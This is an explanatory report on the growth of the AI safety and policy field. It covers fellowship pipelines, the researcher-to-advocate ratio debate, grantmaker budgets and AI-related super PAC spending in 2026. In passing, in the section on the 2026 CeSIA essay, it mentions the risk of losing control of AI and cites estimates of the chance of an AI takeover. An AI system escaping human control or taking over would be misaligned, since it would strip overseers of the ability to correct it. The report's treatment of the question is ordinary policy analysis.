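The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. According to its job posting *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 in 2026.

TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026 and includes AI among the duties of nine, though it doesn't set any places aside for AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs three-month fellowships in Britain and Washington. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a three-month fellowship, in Washington or remotely, for anyone from undergraduates to senior experts, according to Opportunities for Youth's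 *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026). The Talos Fellowship prepares people for AI policy work in Europe.

On the technical side, MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that safety research requires. LASR Labs, in London, has small teams write a research paper, and SPAR matches part-time researchers with mentors. Anthropic's own fellowship admitted about 2% of applicants, as Ryan Kidd of MATS recalled in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution.

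Some programs take both technical and governance researchers, including ERA in Cambridge, England, and MATS, which gives about a tenth of its places to governance. A dash in the table marks a missing figure, which the program may have published elsewhere.

| Program | Side | First year | Latest known cohort | Applications | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Policy, including biotechnology | 2022 | 35 (2026) | — | Over 90% of alumni moved to full-time policy or government roles |
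| GovAI | Policy | By 2022 | — | — | Governments, AI companies and think tanks; no shares |
| IAPS | Policy | By 2025 | — | — | — |
| Talos | Policy | 2022 | — | — | — |
| TechCongress | Policy, all technologies | 2016 | 15 (2026), nine with AI duties | — | All 15 in Congress |
| MATS | **Both**, mainly technical | 2021 | About 120 (summer 2026) | About 2,200 | 80% of pre-2025 alumni in AI safety or security; 10% co-founded startups |
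| ERA | **Both** | By 2022 | — | — | — |
| ARENA | Technical | About 2023 | — | — | — |
| SPAR | **Both**, mainly technical | 2023 | — | — | — |
| LASR Labs | Technical | 2023 | — | — | — |
| Anthropic Fellows | Technical | 2025 | — | About 2% admitted | — |

Adding up the fellowship cohorts would count some people more than once. For example, IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* describes one fellow who had just finished a GovAI fellowship.

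### Policy programs older than ChatGPT

Horizon, GovAI's fellowships, TechCongress and Talos all started before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Horizon's later growth is the best documented. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 27 fellows in Horizon's 2025 cohort, and the 2026 cohort had 35. In 2025 Horizon launched the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote program that served more than 60 people in its first two cohorts and can give a participant up to $100,000 to move into AI policy. Horizon said its staff capacity was the main limit on its fellowship's growth.

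GovAI published its first research agenda in 2018, according to its *Winter Fellowship 2026*. It has since added the Washington fellowship and a track for people who want jobs that aren't mainly research. TechCongress's list shows how much of its fellows' work now involves AI, but it covers only one year, so it can't show growth. Talos began in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship.

TechCongress is older than MATS, which started in late 2021, but Horizon first placed fellows in 2022 and IAPS started in 2023. So Kidd was only partly right to remember the governance programs as older than MATS. Still, people were organizing to train AI policy specialists before the rush of new policy organizations.

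### Two routes into a job

Horizon's fellows start with three months of part-time training in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spend about two months looking for a host, while Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces Horizon's call for applications, lists a base salary of $130,000 for a standard fellow. Horizon pays the salary while the host directs the work, so a congressional office can gain an AI specialist without paying for one. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks.

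Horizon has claimed a placement rate of 100%, or nearly 100% in the later call, meaning that almost every fellow found a host for the fellowship itself. Over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles afterward, which is a better measure of careers. That figure includes biotechnology specialists, and a policy job may not involve AI.

A MATS fellow spends 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, and most then continue for another six to 12 months. The fellow leaves with a reference from someone employers know and, ideally, a paper. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS found that the reference often matters more. Organizations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they wanted recruits who needed little help. To identify them, they trusted the judgment of a colleague who had worked with the candidate.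 A fellowship gives the mentor several months to form that judgment.

MATS alumni have gone to AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. One founder, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, said in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without the program. Several of the founders met in the program and followed one another's research before committing to anything.

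Counts of new organizations miss much of the growth in policy work, because the largest policy fellowship sends people into existing institutions. A Horizon fellow who joins the Commerce Department may influence AI policy a good deal without adding to the number of policy organizations, while a MATS fellow who starts a four-person nonprofit adds one technical organization.

Some people have moved from technical safety work to policy. Thomas Larsen, who surveyed the technical field in 2022, was a MATS fellow and then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before founding the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Kay Kozaronek, another MATS alumnus and a co-founder of Catalyze Impact, now works on AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats together with safety specialists.

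MATS has kept governance at roughly a tenth of its places for about two years, although the program has grown. Kidd said this was partly because the committee of 20 to 40 researchers and organization leaders that rates prospective mentors has tended to rate those in governance lower. He also thought good governance research was harder to do, since it is less clear what anyone could act on, and said other programs already specialized in it. People MATS interviewed about hiring said many technically strong candidates for governance jobs did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learn much of this only by working in government, which Horizon and TechCongress offer and a research fellowship usually does not. MATS had interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, but the complaint is specific enough to take seriously.

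### Whether AI companies absorb potential founders

AI companies can generally pay more than nonprofits, and they can give researchers access to unreleased models. They may therefore be hiring people who would otherwise have started nonprofits. If so, that could help explain why the number of new technical safety organizations rose less sharply after ChatGPT than the number of new policy organizations.

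The companies recruit from the same pool. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, while FAR AI, a research nonprofit, was doubling. MATS features 13 alumni on its home page. Three of them work at Anthropic, more than at any other organization, and at least five have helped found an organization. MATS presumably chose these alumni to promote the program, so they are not a representative sample.

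No published MATS figure reliably shows what share of alumni work at companies. The 80% figure combines companies with nonprofits, universities and government. A 2025 survey of 123 alumni separates AI safety organizations from leading AI companies, but its results are hard to believe. Among 18 respondents from the most recent cohort, 94% were recorded as working at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading company. According to the survey's summary, between 50% and 80% or more of respondents worked at safety nonprofits or businesses. An error in coding the answers seems likely. Respondents also chose to take part, so successful alumni were probably overrepresented.

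In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work. MATS also reported that three alumni were working to make AI more capable, two of them on the initial training of Anthropic's models. That is a small loss to the safety field, but it doesn't show how many potential founders went to AI companies, because a safety researcher at Anthropic is also unavailable to start a nonprofit.

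One rough test is whether the share of founders falls as company hiring accelerates. The published share is always about 10%, but its definition changes, so the figures can't show a trend. When MATS had trained 446 people, it reported the share of alumni who had co-founded AI safety startups. The later version covers only alumni who finished before 2025 and counts only startups that are still active. In a fundraising appeal, Kidd counted people who had founded "AI safety orgs or teams," which could include teams inside companies.

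They do suggest that companies have not hired away all the potential founders. Ten percent of 446 is about 45 people, compared with the 40 technical nonprofits and companies founded between 2021 and September 2025 in the recount of McAleese's list. Several alumni may have started the same organization, and some of their startups are not on that list, but MATS has clearly been a major source of founders.

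Company hiring also overlaps with fellowships less than the growth figures suggest. According to the 2025 interviews, the companies separate safety research from building the results into products. They fill most of the product roles from their own engineering staff, since that work requires years of experience with large codebases. Fellows compete mainly for the research roles. Company staff sometimes go on to found organizations, as founders of METR, Palisade and Goodfire did. Working at a company may delay them from doing so, or give them the experience to try.

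The companies probably hire some would-be founders, but placement data can't show that this reduced the number of new nonprofits. To test that, someone would have to compare how often people who received company offers, and similar people who narrowly missed them, went on to start organizations.

### Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates

People in AI policy also disagree about where people should go. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated how many people worked on AI governance in the United States and how they were split between research and advocacy. He sorted people mainly by job title, using organizations' websites and some LinkedIn profiles. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and staff in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers' time according to what their teams did, and support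 staff according to their organization's mix of work.

Green-Lowe left out government employees, professors without a link to a policy or research institute, technical alignment researchers, people who mainly recruit, raise money or organize conferences for the field, and anyone who seemed to want AI companies left entirely to themselves. He also left out Epoch AI's 22 staff, because most of their research is about forecasting AI progress, not governing it, and the ten people at his own organization, because it was short of money and likely to lose them.

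Green-Lowe counted the full-time equivalent of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between three and four. He thought that leaving out Britain understated the imbalance, since GovAI alone had 32 research positions there and he knew of no British group of similar size that lobbied the US government. However, counting all ten of his own staff as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1.

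He did not publish his list of names, because some organizations prefer not to advertise their interest in catastrophic risk, but he offered to share it with people he trusted. Readers therefore can't easily check the borderline cases, and there must be many. For example, a policy analyst at an advocacy group may spend much of the week briefing congressional staff.

Some researchers also do advocacy as part of their jobs. At GovAI, "researchers do their own policy engagement," according to Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships*. Green-Lowe adjusted for this by assuming that every researcher spent 10% of their time on advocacy and was half as effective per hour as a full-time advocate. With about 200 researchers, this subtracts the equivalent of 20 from research and adds the equivalent of 10 to advocacy, leaving roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still almost three to one.

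He discounted part-time advocacy because a part-time advocate gets less practice, may live far from Washington, and can't justify the expensive subscriptions and office near the Capitol that help a full-time lobbyist. But both numbers are guesses, and the ratio depends heavily on them. If researchers spent 20% of their time on advocacy and were as good at it as the specialists, the ratio would be about 1.7.

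New advocacy groups outnumber new research groups in every period of the founding records. The estimate can still be correct if older research institutes employed many more people than the new advocacy groups. It predates Public First Action and several other advocacy groups, so the ratio may be quite different in late 2026.

### The argument for a larger advocacy team

Green-Lowe thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that the main problem in AI governance is that companies gain from releasing models early while other people bear much of the risk. Even if everyone who matters understood this, the incentives would remain until somebody changed the law. In his view, advocacy works directly on the problem, and research helps only by making advocates more effective.

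From this he concluded that a support worker's value grows with the number of people they support. A crew of 1,000 builders should have a surveyor, because better-placed plots help all of them. But two friends building houses on the same land should both build, since they will finish only a few houses a year however neatly they mark out the plots. By the same reasoning, three researchers are of limited use to one advocate who has no time to present all their ideas. The problem gets worse when an abstract paper helps a policy specialist, who helps someone draft a bill, who helps a lobbyist promote it, because each stage needs enough people to use the work of the one before.

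The arithmetic is sound if research reaches officials only through advocates, but it often reaches them in other ways. A think tank can advise a federal agency directly, for example. Ten lobbyists can also cite the same paper for years. And some proposals take longer to work out than to explain. Ten researchers might need a year to design a way to verify an international limit on computing power, and one advocate could then describe it in an afternoon.

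Green-Lowe's remedy has another weakness. He wanted as many academic researchers as possible to move into advocacy, but he also argued against relying on researchers as part-time advocates, partly because they tend to lack the temperament. He thought anyone could improve with practice. He also wanted those who stayed in research to choose subjects that advocates could use, which seems easier than turning researchers into advocates.

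Readers also worried that advocacy can backfire. One pointed out that safety advocates had worked with the Biden administration, and that many Republicans opposed their ideas just because the administration had adopted some of them. Green-Lowe agreed that it had been careless to back an executive order that only one party supported, and he advised groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He thought Republican opposition was weak, since the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting for the new administration to take a position. Another reader defended the order, arguing that companies that must report bad test results have a reason to improve them.

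Green-Lowe also said that bipartisan advocacy, at least, is harmless, which is too strong. Two parties can agree on a badly written law, and it may then be harder to repeal than an executive order. His advice makes AI safety less likely to become a partisan cause, but advocates can still ask for the wrong policy.

Supporters of more research also argued that the policies still need working out. Green-Lowe replied that some measures are clearly better than nothing. He said a company should have to consult someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He thought critics should have to name a specific harm. One possibility is that companies would move abroad, but he considered this unlikely because they already pay very high rents to stay near San Francisco. A reader replied that investment would still tend to drift to countries with lighter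 rules. Another answered that a company could escape American rules only by giving up American customers. Green-Lowe was willing to give up a little American influence to avoid a large risk of catastrophe. That trade is reasonable if the rules would greatly reduce the risk, which depends on their details.

Green-Lowe is probably right that lawmakers don't need a complete theory of AI before requiring an outside check. But a bill has to specify which models it covers, who may check them and what happens if they fail. The 2023 executive order needed a threshold, and someone had to propose 10²⁶ operations. Green-Lowe did not oppose this kind of research, which is close to advocacy. His argument is strongest against abstract papers that mention no particular law, which he thought made up most of the field's output.

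### The 2026 essay on political will

In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA, the French safety organization, made a similar case in an essay based on experience with European and international bodies. The essay argues that political will is the current bottleneck, since companies leave many known safety measures unused and most of the people who could require them have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. It puts the number of people who matter at between 100 and 1,000, and estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author met in international forums did not yet understand the basic problem.

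About 40 members of Congress, or roughly 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, under 1% discussed human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Around 7% raised loss of control more broadly, a figure added to the essay after a reader pointed it out.

The essay recommends repeated conversations, because a single meeting rarely changes anyone's mind. It also calls for at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. Its figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate is Green-Lowe's from the year before, so it is not independent evidence of the imbalance. The author runs an organization that does this kind of advocacy and would benefit if funders agreed, a conflict of interest the essay acknowledges at the start.

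Critics mostly attacked the claim that good measures already exist. One doubted that current best practices would achieve even most of what is needed. The author replied that people would find out by putting cheap measures into practice, since incident reports and outside tests produce evidence about whether stronger rules are needed. The essay had also cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 45% to 7%. Greenblatt responded that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction, and the author gave Greenblatt's newer figure, 19%, in a footnote. All three figures are one person's judgment, and the case for advocacy doesn't need them to be exact.

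The essay also addresses the objection that an organization known for advocacy may lose its invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings. The author had felt this pressure and had once agreed to take a page about risks off CeSIA's website. The essay proposes a division of labor, with some groups speaking bluntly and others keeping their standing as neutral experts. That is sensible, but it means that a single target ratio for the whole field is little help in deciding whom any one organization should hire.

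The skeptic of best practices nevertheless agreed that a decent share of researchers below the top tier should move into advocacy if they were good enough at it and had the chance.

### Training for advocates

In 2025 a contributor to an online discussion complained that no fellowship trained people to go directly into AI safety advocacy, while more than ten trained researchers. Someone replied that their group had just run the first AI Safety Advocacy Fellowship, with promising results. The contributor, who had not heard of it, called its week on policymakers and grassroots organizing a big improvement, though the program seemed to treat advocacy broadly and include journalism. The original claim was therefore slightly wrong, but fellowships for researchers still far outnumbered those for advocates.

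In 2026, the CeSIA essay still criticized the field for having no pipeline for lobbyists. The nearest new option was GovAI's applied track. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists policy engagement among the roles most in demand, along with operations, communications and program management. But the applied track is not simply training for advocates, since GovAI directs people to its research track if they want to present research to policymakers.

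Horizon runs workshops as well as its fellowship. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) reports that some of the previous year's participants now work at or with the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These programs mainly prepare people to advise or become officials rather than to lobby, though lobbying requires many of the same skills.

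In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and people who build up the field, and encouraged policy professionals to apply. Kidd said that MATS had spent nothing on advocacy, partly because of its charity status and partly because it wants both political parties to see it as neutral. Charity law limits how much MATS may lobby but doesn't forbid teaching people how legislation works, so neutrality is probably the more important reason. MATS has, however, taken on David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, as a mentor for research that includes studying which messages about AI lead to action.

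A shortage of advocacy fellowships may matter less than the comparison with research programs suggests, because people have long learned to lobby by working in Washington. Varun Krovi of the CAIS Action Fund and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation both came from Congress. An advocacy group can hire such people and teach them about AI. This approach works less well for groups that want campaigners who already understand the technical arguments, or that work in countries with few experienced lobbyists. The CeSIA essay estimated that perhaps five people in France were meeting policymakers and journalists about these risks.

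## Grants, investments and political donations: where the money went

The new organizations have been funded mainly by grants, investments and political donations. Grants go to both policy and technical groups, investments go to technical companies, and political donations go to super PACs and related nonprofits, which work only on policy. Donations to super PACs are much easier to trace than the other funding because super PACs have to name their donors and itemize their spending. Grantmakers may keep some gifts private, and startups can raise money without announcing how much.

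### What the grantmakers gave

A digest of AI safety funders, compiled in mid-2026, estimated what each had given in 2025 and what it would give in 2026. These five expected to give the most in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
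| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Longview advises wealthy donors and mostly recommends grants for them to make. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Including the smaller funders, the digest's figures total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounted for more than 70% of the 2025 total.

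The digest warned that many of its numbers were best guesses from public information and that it counted some money twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that has begun making small grants. Coefficient's 2025 figure includes only the grants it published from two of its funds, so it omits any private AI safety grants. Longview's 2026 figure is also uncertain. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the digest doubled that increase to cover the full year. If one donor made an unusually large gift that spring, the estimate counts it twice. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, so the $250 million is a guess at the share for AI safety.

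These totals include grants to universities, fellowships and organizations much older than ChatGPT, so they set at most an upper limit on what organizations founded since 2022 received. The digest didn't sort the money by recipient, so it can't show how much went to those newer organizations or how it was divided between policy and technical groups.

The overall growth is more credible than any single figure. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes the field in spring 2026 as just short of a large increase in funding. Coefficient also has far more people to review applications. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only person there working mainly on technical safety grants. By mid-2026, according to the digest, there were 70 full-time equivalents working on AI safety.

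Grant sizes also differ greatly between funders. In 2025 Coefficient's published grants averaged about $1.8 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's about $390,000, and those on Manifund about $26,000. Manifund is an online platform where individual grantmakers can approve a project within days. The averages include renewals for established groups, but they suggest why a founder without a track record might try a small funder first.

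### First grants to six organizations

Open Philanthropy at first funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) through its parent, Rethink Priorities, and IAPS later received grants in its own name. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) started with its co-founder's money, and Open Philanthropy later made large grants for both its lobbying and its charitable work. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict safety laws, relied on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the only large grantmaker known to have supported it.

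Among the technical safety organizations, Apollo Research received a startup grant of about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2023, within weeks of its public launch. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, began in 2025 with roughly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Luthien started with nearly $190,000 raised from Catalyze Impact's circle of donors.

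Open Philanthropy supported four of the six. It backed Apollo and LawZero from the start, but it funded IAPS through a parent organization and ARI only after the founder had paid its first expenses. Six organizations with unusually good records can't establish a general rule, but they fit many advocates' complaint that a policy group has to survive for a while before a large grantmaker will consider it.

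### How the collapse of FTX confuses the comparison

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had opened that February. By September it had committed more than $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. The Center for AI Safety, then a few months old, received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September, according to the lawyers handling the bankruptcy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, promised to return an unspent FTX grant of $1.25 million.

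Comparing organizations founded before and after ChatGPT therefore also means comparing a year of unusually plentiful funding with the year after a major donor disappeared. This matters most for the technical groups, whose foundings fell from 13 in 2022 to nine in 2023 in the recount of Stephen McAleese's list. ChatGPT may have had little effect on technical founders, or it may have encouraged many of them just as funding ran short. FTX may also have raised the 2022 figure, which would make the later years look flat by comparison.

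The number of new policy organizations rose from two in 2022 to five in 2023, which is harder to attribute to FTX's bankruptcy. Losing a large donor should have reduced the number, so the increase might have been larger without the bankruptcy. But the collapse did free up some experienced people. Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Future Fund until its staff resigned in November 2022, later co-founded the Secure AI Project.

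Comparing AI policy with biosecurity could help separate the effects of FTX's collapse from those of ChatGPT's release. FTX funded biosecurity too, but ChatGPT affected that field much less. If fewer biosecurity organizations were founded after 2022 while more AI policy organizations were, the difference would give a rough idea of how much ChatGPT and the events that followed it contributed to the increase in AI policy organizations.

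### Why lobbying groups are harder to fund

Tristan Williams, who worked at the Center for AI Policy until it closed in 2025 for lack of money, then examined how the field's funders treated advocacy. Tax law is one obstacle to funding it. Donations to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts through which people give to charity) and corporate matching programs can't give to one at all. He estimates that this rules out about 38% of American giving. A charity that passes too much money to lobbyists can also endanger its own tax status.

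As of 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported several 501(c)(4)s, including the CAIS Action Fund. Open Philanthropy had publicly listed a gift to only one, ARI. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, excluded such groups from its AI recommendations, and the Long-Term Future Fund did not appear to have supported any. Williams found no such grants from Longview either, but Longview publishes few of its grants, and a grantmaker may have particular reason to keep gifts to lobbyists private.

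Grantmakers had reasons besides tax law to be cautious about funding advocacy. It can backfire, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only the money. Some funders also worried that a weak group would take up some of the little time congressional staff have for AI, leaving less for a better one. Williams accepted the first concern but thought funders set the bar too high, since AI was becoming a political issue whether or not they paid for advocacy. He doubted the second, because a staffer who finds one meeting useful may be more willing to attend another. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the first meeting was.

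Advocacy is also difficult to evaluate, because a lobbyist's best work may be a private conversation that changes one clause in a bill, while a researcher can show a grantmaker a paper. Williams calculated that the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, which may make them more comfortable judging papers. Foundations could correct this imbalance by hiring people who have worked in Congress. In mid-2026 Coefficient was recruiting for Washington-based roles in American AI policy.

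### How much money reached advocates

Williams estimated in 2025 that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of the money spent on AI safety. He defined direct advocacy as roughly the work a 501(c)(4) does, such as lobbying, so the figure leaves out most think tanks. He got less than 2% from published grants alone, then raised the estimate to allow for private grants and individual donors. Someone familiar with the field's funding thought the share was between 1% and 10%, with 2.5% the most likely. Williams applied the 2.5% to a guess of $800 million for the whole field and got $20 million a year for direct advocacy.

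Williams was 90% confident that advocacy's share of the field's spending was between 1% and 15%, and he put total spending between $400 million and $2 billion. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives $4 million for advocacy, and multiplying the high ends gives $300 million. Using the funder digest's 2025 total of about $550 million would lower his central estimate to about $14 million, though the digest also omits private gifts.

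Williams's central estimate looks too low given ARI's budget. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by a contractor, says that ARI alone was likely running on more than $20 million a year in spring 2026. If so, ARI was using as much money as Williams had estimated for all advocates in the field combined.

The two figures are not quite comparable. ARI has its own policy research staff, so some of its spending is not direct advocacy, and its budget may have grown after Williams made his estimate. The contractor's figure is a guess, and it would mean spending almost $600,000 for each of ARI's 34 employees, which salaries alone could hardly explain. ARI might also have a large advertising budget, hire outside consultants or make grants to other groups, or the guess may be too high.

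Tax filings should eventually settle the question, because a 501(c)(4) has to report its total revenue and spending each year. ARI's return for 2026 is not due until May 2027, and an extension could delay it until November. The field's total depends heavily on its largest group. The CAIS Action Fund, one of the smaller groups, reported spending $139,139 in 2023, and a dozen groups of that size would add less than $2 million. If ARI spends over $20 million, Williams's estimate was too low for 2026 and probably somewhat low for 2025. If ARI spends half that, his estimate could still be about right for 2025.

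### Investment in technical companies

Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced a $150 million investment round in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The round was five times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give the entire field that year. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, two-thirds of it in 2025. Its total is more than five times all the grants the digest counted for 2025.

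Adding these sums to the grants would give a misleading total for AI safety. Investors expect to profit, so Goodfire has to spend some of its money on sales and on features that customers want. Most of Safe Superintelligence's money will probably go toward making AI more capable. A funding round may also have to last several years, while the digest's figures are annual. Safe Superintelligence raised so much that a combined total would depend mostly on whether it was counted as a safety organization.

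Money can also move between charity and investment. In September 2023 Ought, a charity that did alignment research, transferred most of its staff to a new public benefit corporation, Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Elicit raised $22 million in early 2025 at a valuation of $100 million. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* compared this to OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins and raised the question of how Ought's donors felt about having paid for a company's research. A reader who was friends with Elicit's founders replied that Ought had spent about $10 million in total and had recovered about $8 million by selling its shares. The reader added that Ought could use that money for its charitable mission and had recently given perhaps $1 million to another nonprofit. A full accounting of Ought would therefore include some of the same money as a donation, as proceeds from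 a share sale and as a new grant.

Technical nonprofits such as Timaeus and LawZero still depend on donors, as do most advocacy groups. A few technical companies hold most of the money from investors, so comparing average funding for technical and policy organizations would obscure this similarity.

### Leading the Future and the money against stricter rules

Political donations became a major source of money for AI policy groups in August 2025, when Leading the Future launched. It started with more than $100 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its organizers copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used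 in 2024 to support friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones.

Election filings show a lower total for the network, $80.8 million in receipts, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, attributed equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. A second $25 million from Brockman would have brought the total above $100 million, but he told OpenAI staff that he no longer planned to give it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, attributed the decision partly to an employee revolt at OpenAI.

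Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January through March, shows that the committee began the year with $39.3 million, received $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $225,222 in interest, and ended March with $51.1 million. It spent nothing directly on ads for or against candidates, but it gave $10 million to other political committees. Two affiliates, Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, do most of the campaigning. Adding the parent committee's transfers to the affiliates' spending would count the same money twice. A related 501(c)(4), Build American AI, does not disclose its donors, so the network's full budget is unknown.

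By mid-October 2026 the network had spent $28.4 million, and its main committee had received no donations in the previous quarter. Its largest target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him in a Democratic congressional primary. Hashim and Irwin found that most of the network's recent money had gone to uncompetitive races, including $200,000 for a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. That is hard to reconcile with a campaign to discourage regulation, unless the network mainly wanted goodwill from likely winners.

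The final total was between $37 million and $39 million. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* lists $36.0 million for Think Big and American Mission through November 11. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) adds $2.51 million from Building the Future, a late affiliate that supported candidates friendly to data centers. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) gives only $27.9 million. PaidForPolitics lists the same amount for ads supporting candidates, so Gage's figure probably leaves out the $8.2 million spent against Bores.

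Gage also lists the Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of Leading the Future and describes it as a pro-AI group that supported Republican Senate candidates. Yet the Alliance promised in its launch release to fight for AI safeguards. It may want protections for children and also oppose broader rules for developers. A launch announcement alone is not enough to tell whether a group supports or opposes regulation.

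### The groups that wanted stronger rules

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Its nonprofit is Brad Carson and Chris Stewart's Public First Action, and its super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Gage reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, half of the $80 million the nonprofit says it has raised. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the super PAC side.

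Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. Public First Action can spend it on other work, such as the $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards that it announced in July 2026 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But when one donor covers a group's persuasion work, other donors' money becomes available for campaigns, so the restriction separates Anthropic from election spending less completely than it may appear to.

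The two Public First super PACs spent $26.8 million on federal races, including $15 million to support Bores. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had opposed Bores and helped defeat him, but Lasher also broadly shared Public First's aims.

Guardrails Alliance began in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC backed by technology workers and unions, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026). By mid-October it and its 501(c)(4) had raised $11.7 million. Its supporters include AI company employees and the American Federation of Teachers. It wants to make AI industry money a liability for any candidate who takes it, so it campaigns mainly against candidates. Some Democrats objected that this could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI. Tomorrow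 Together announced $4 million in spending that October. Its leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy.

Leading the Future's fundraising seems to have led some people to fund its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after he saw the network's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when he thought cryptocurrency money had made candidates afraid to speak. Researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research also gave. In all, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. Some of these donors had probably planned to give anyway, but Eliosoff's account fits the timing, since Public First, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together all appeared after Leading the Future.

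| Group | Aim | Started | Main known donors | Spending on federal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter rules | August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | $37–39 million |
| Public First | Stronger rules | Late 2025 | Anthropic (nonprofit only); Dario Amodei | $26.8 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger rules | June 2026 | AI company employees; unions | At least $1.2 million by mid-October |
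| Tomorrow Together | Stronger rules | By October 2026 | Democratic donors | $4 million announced |

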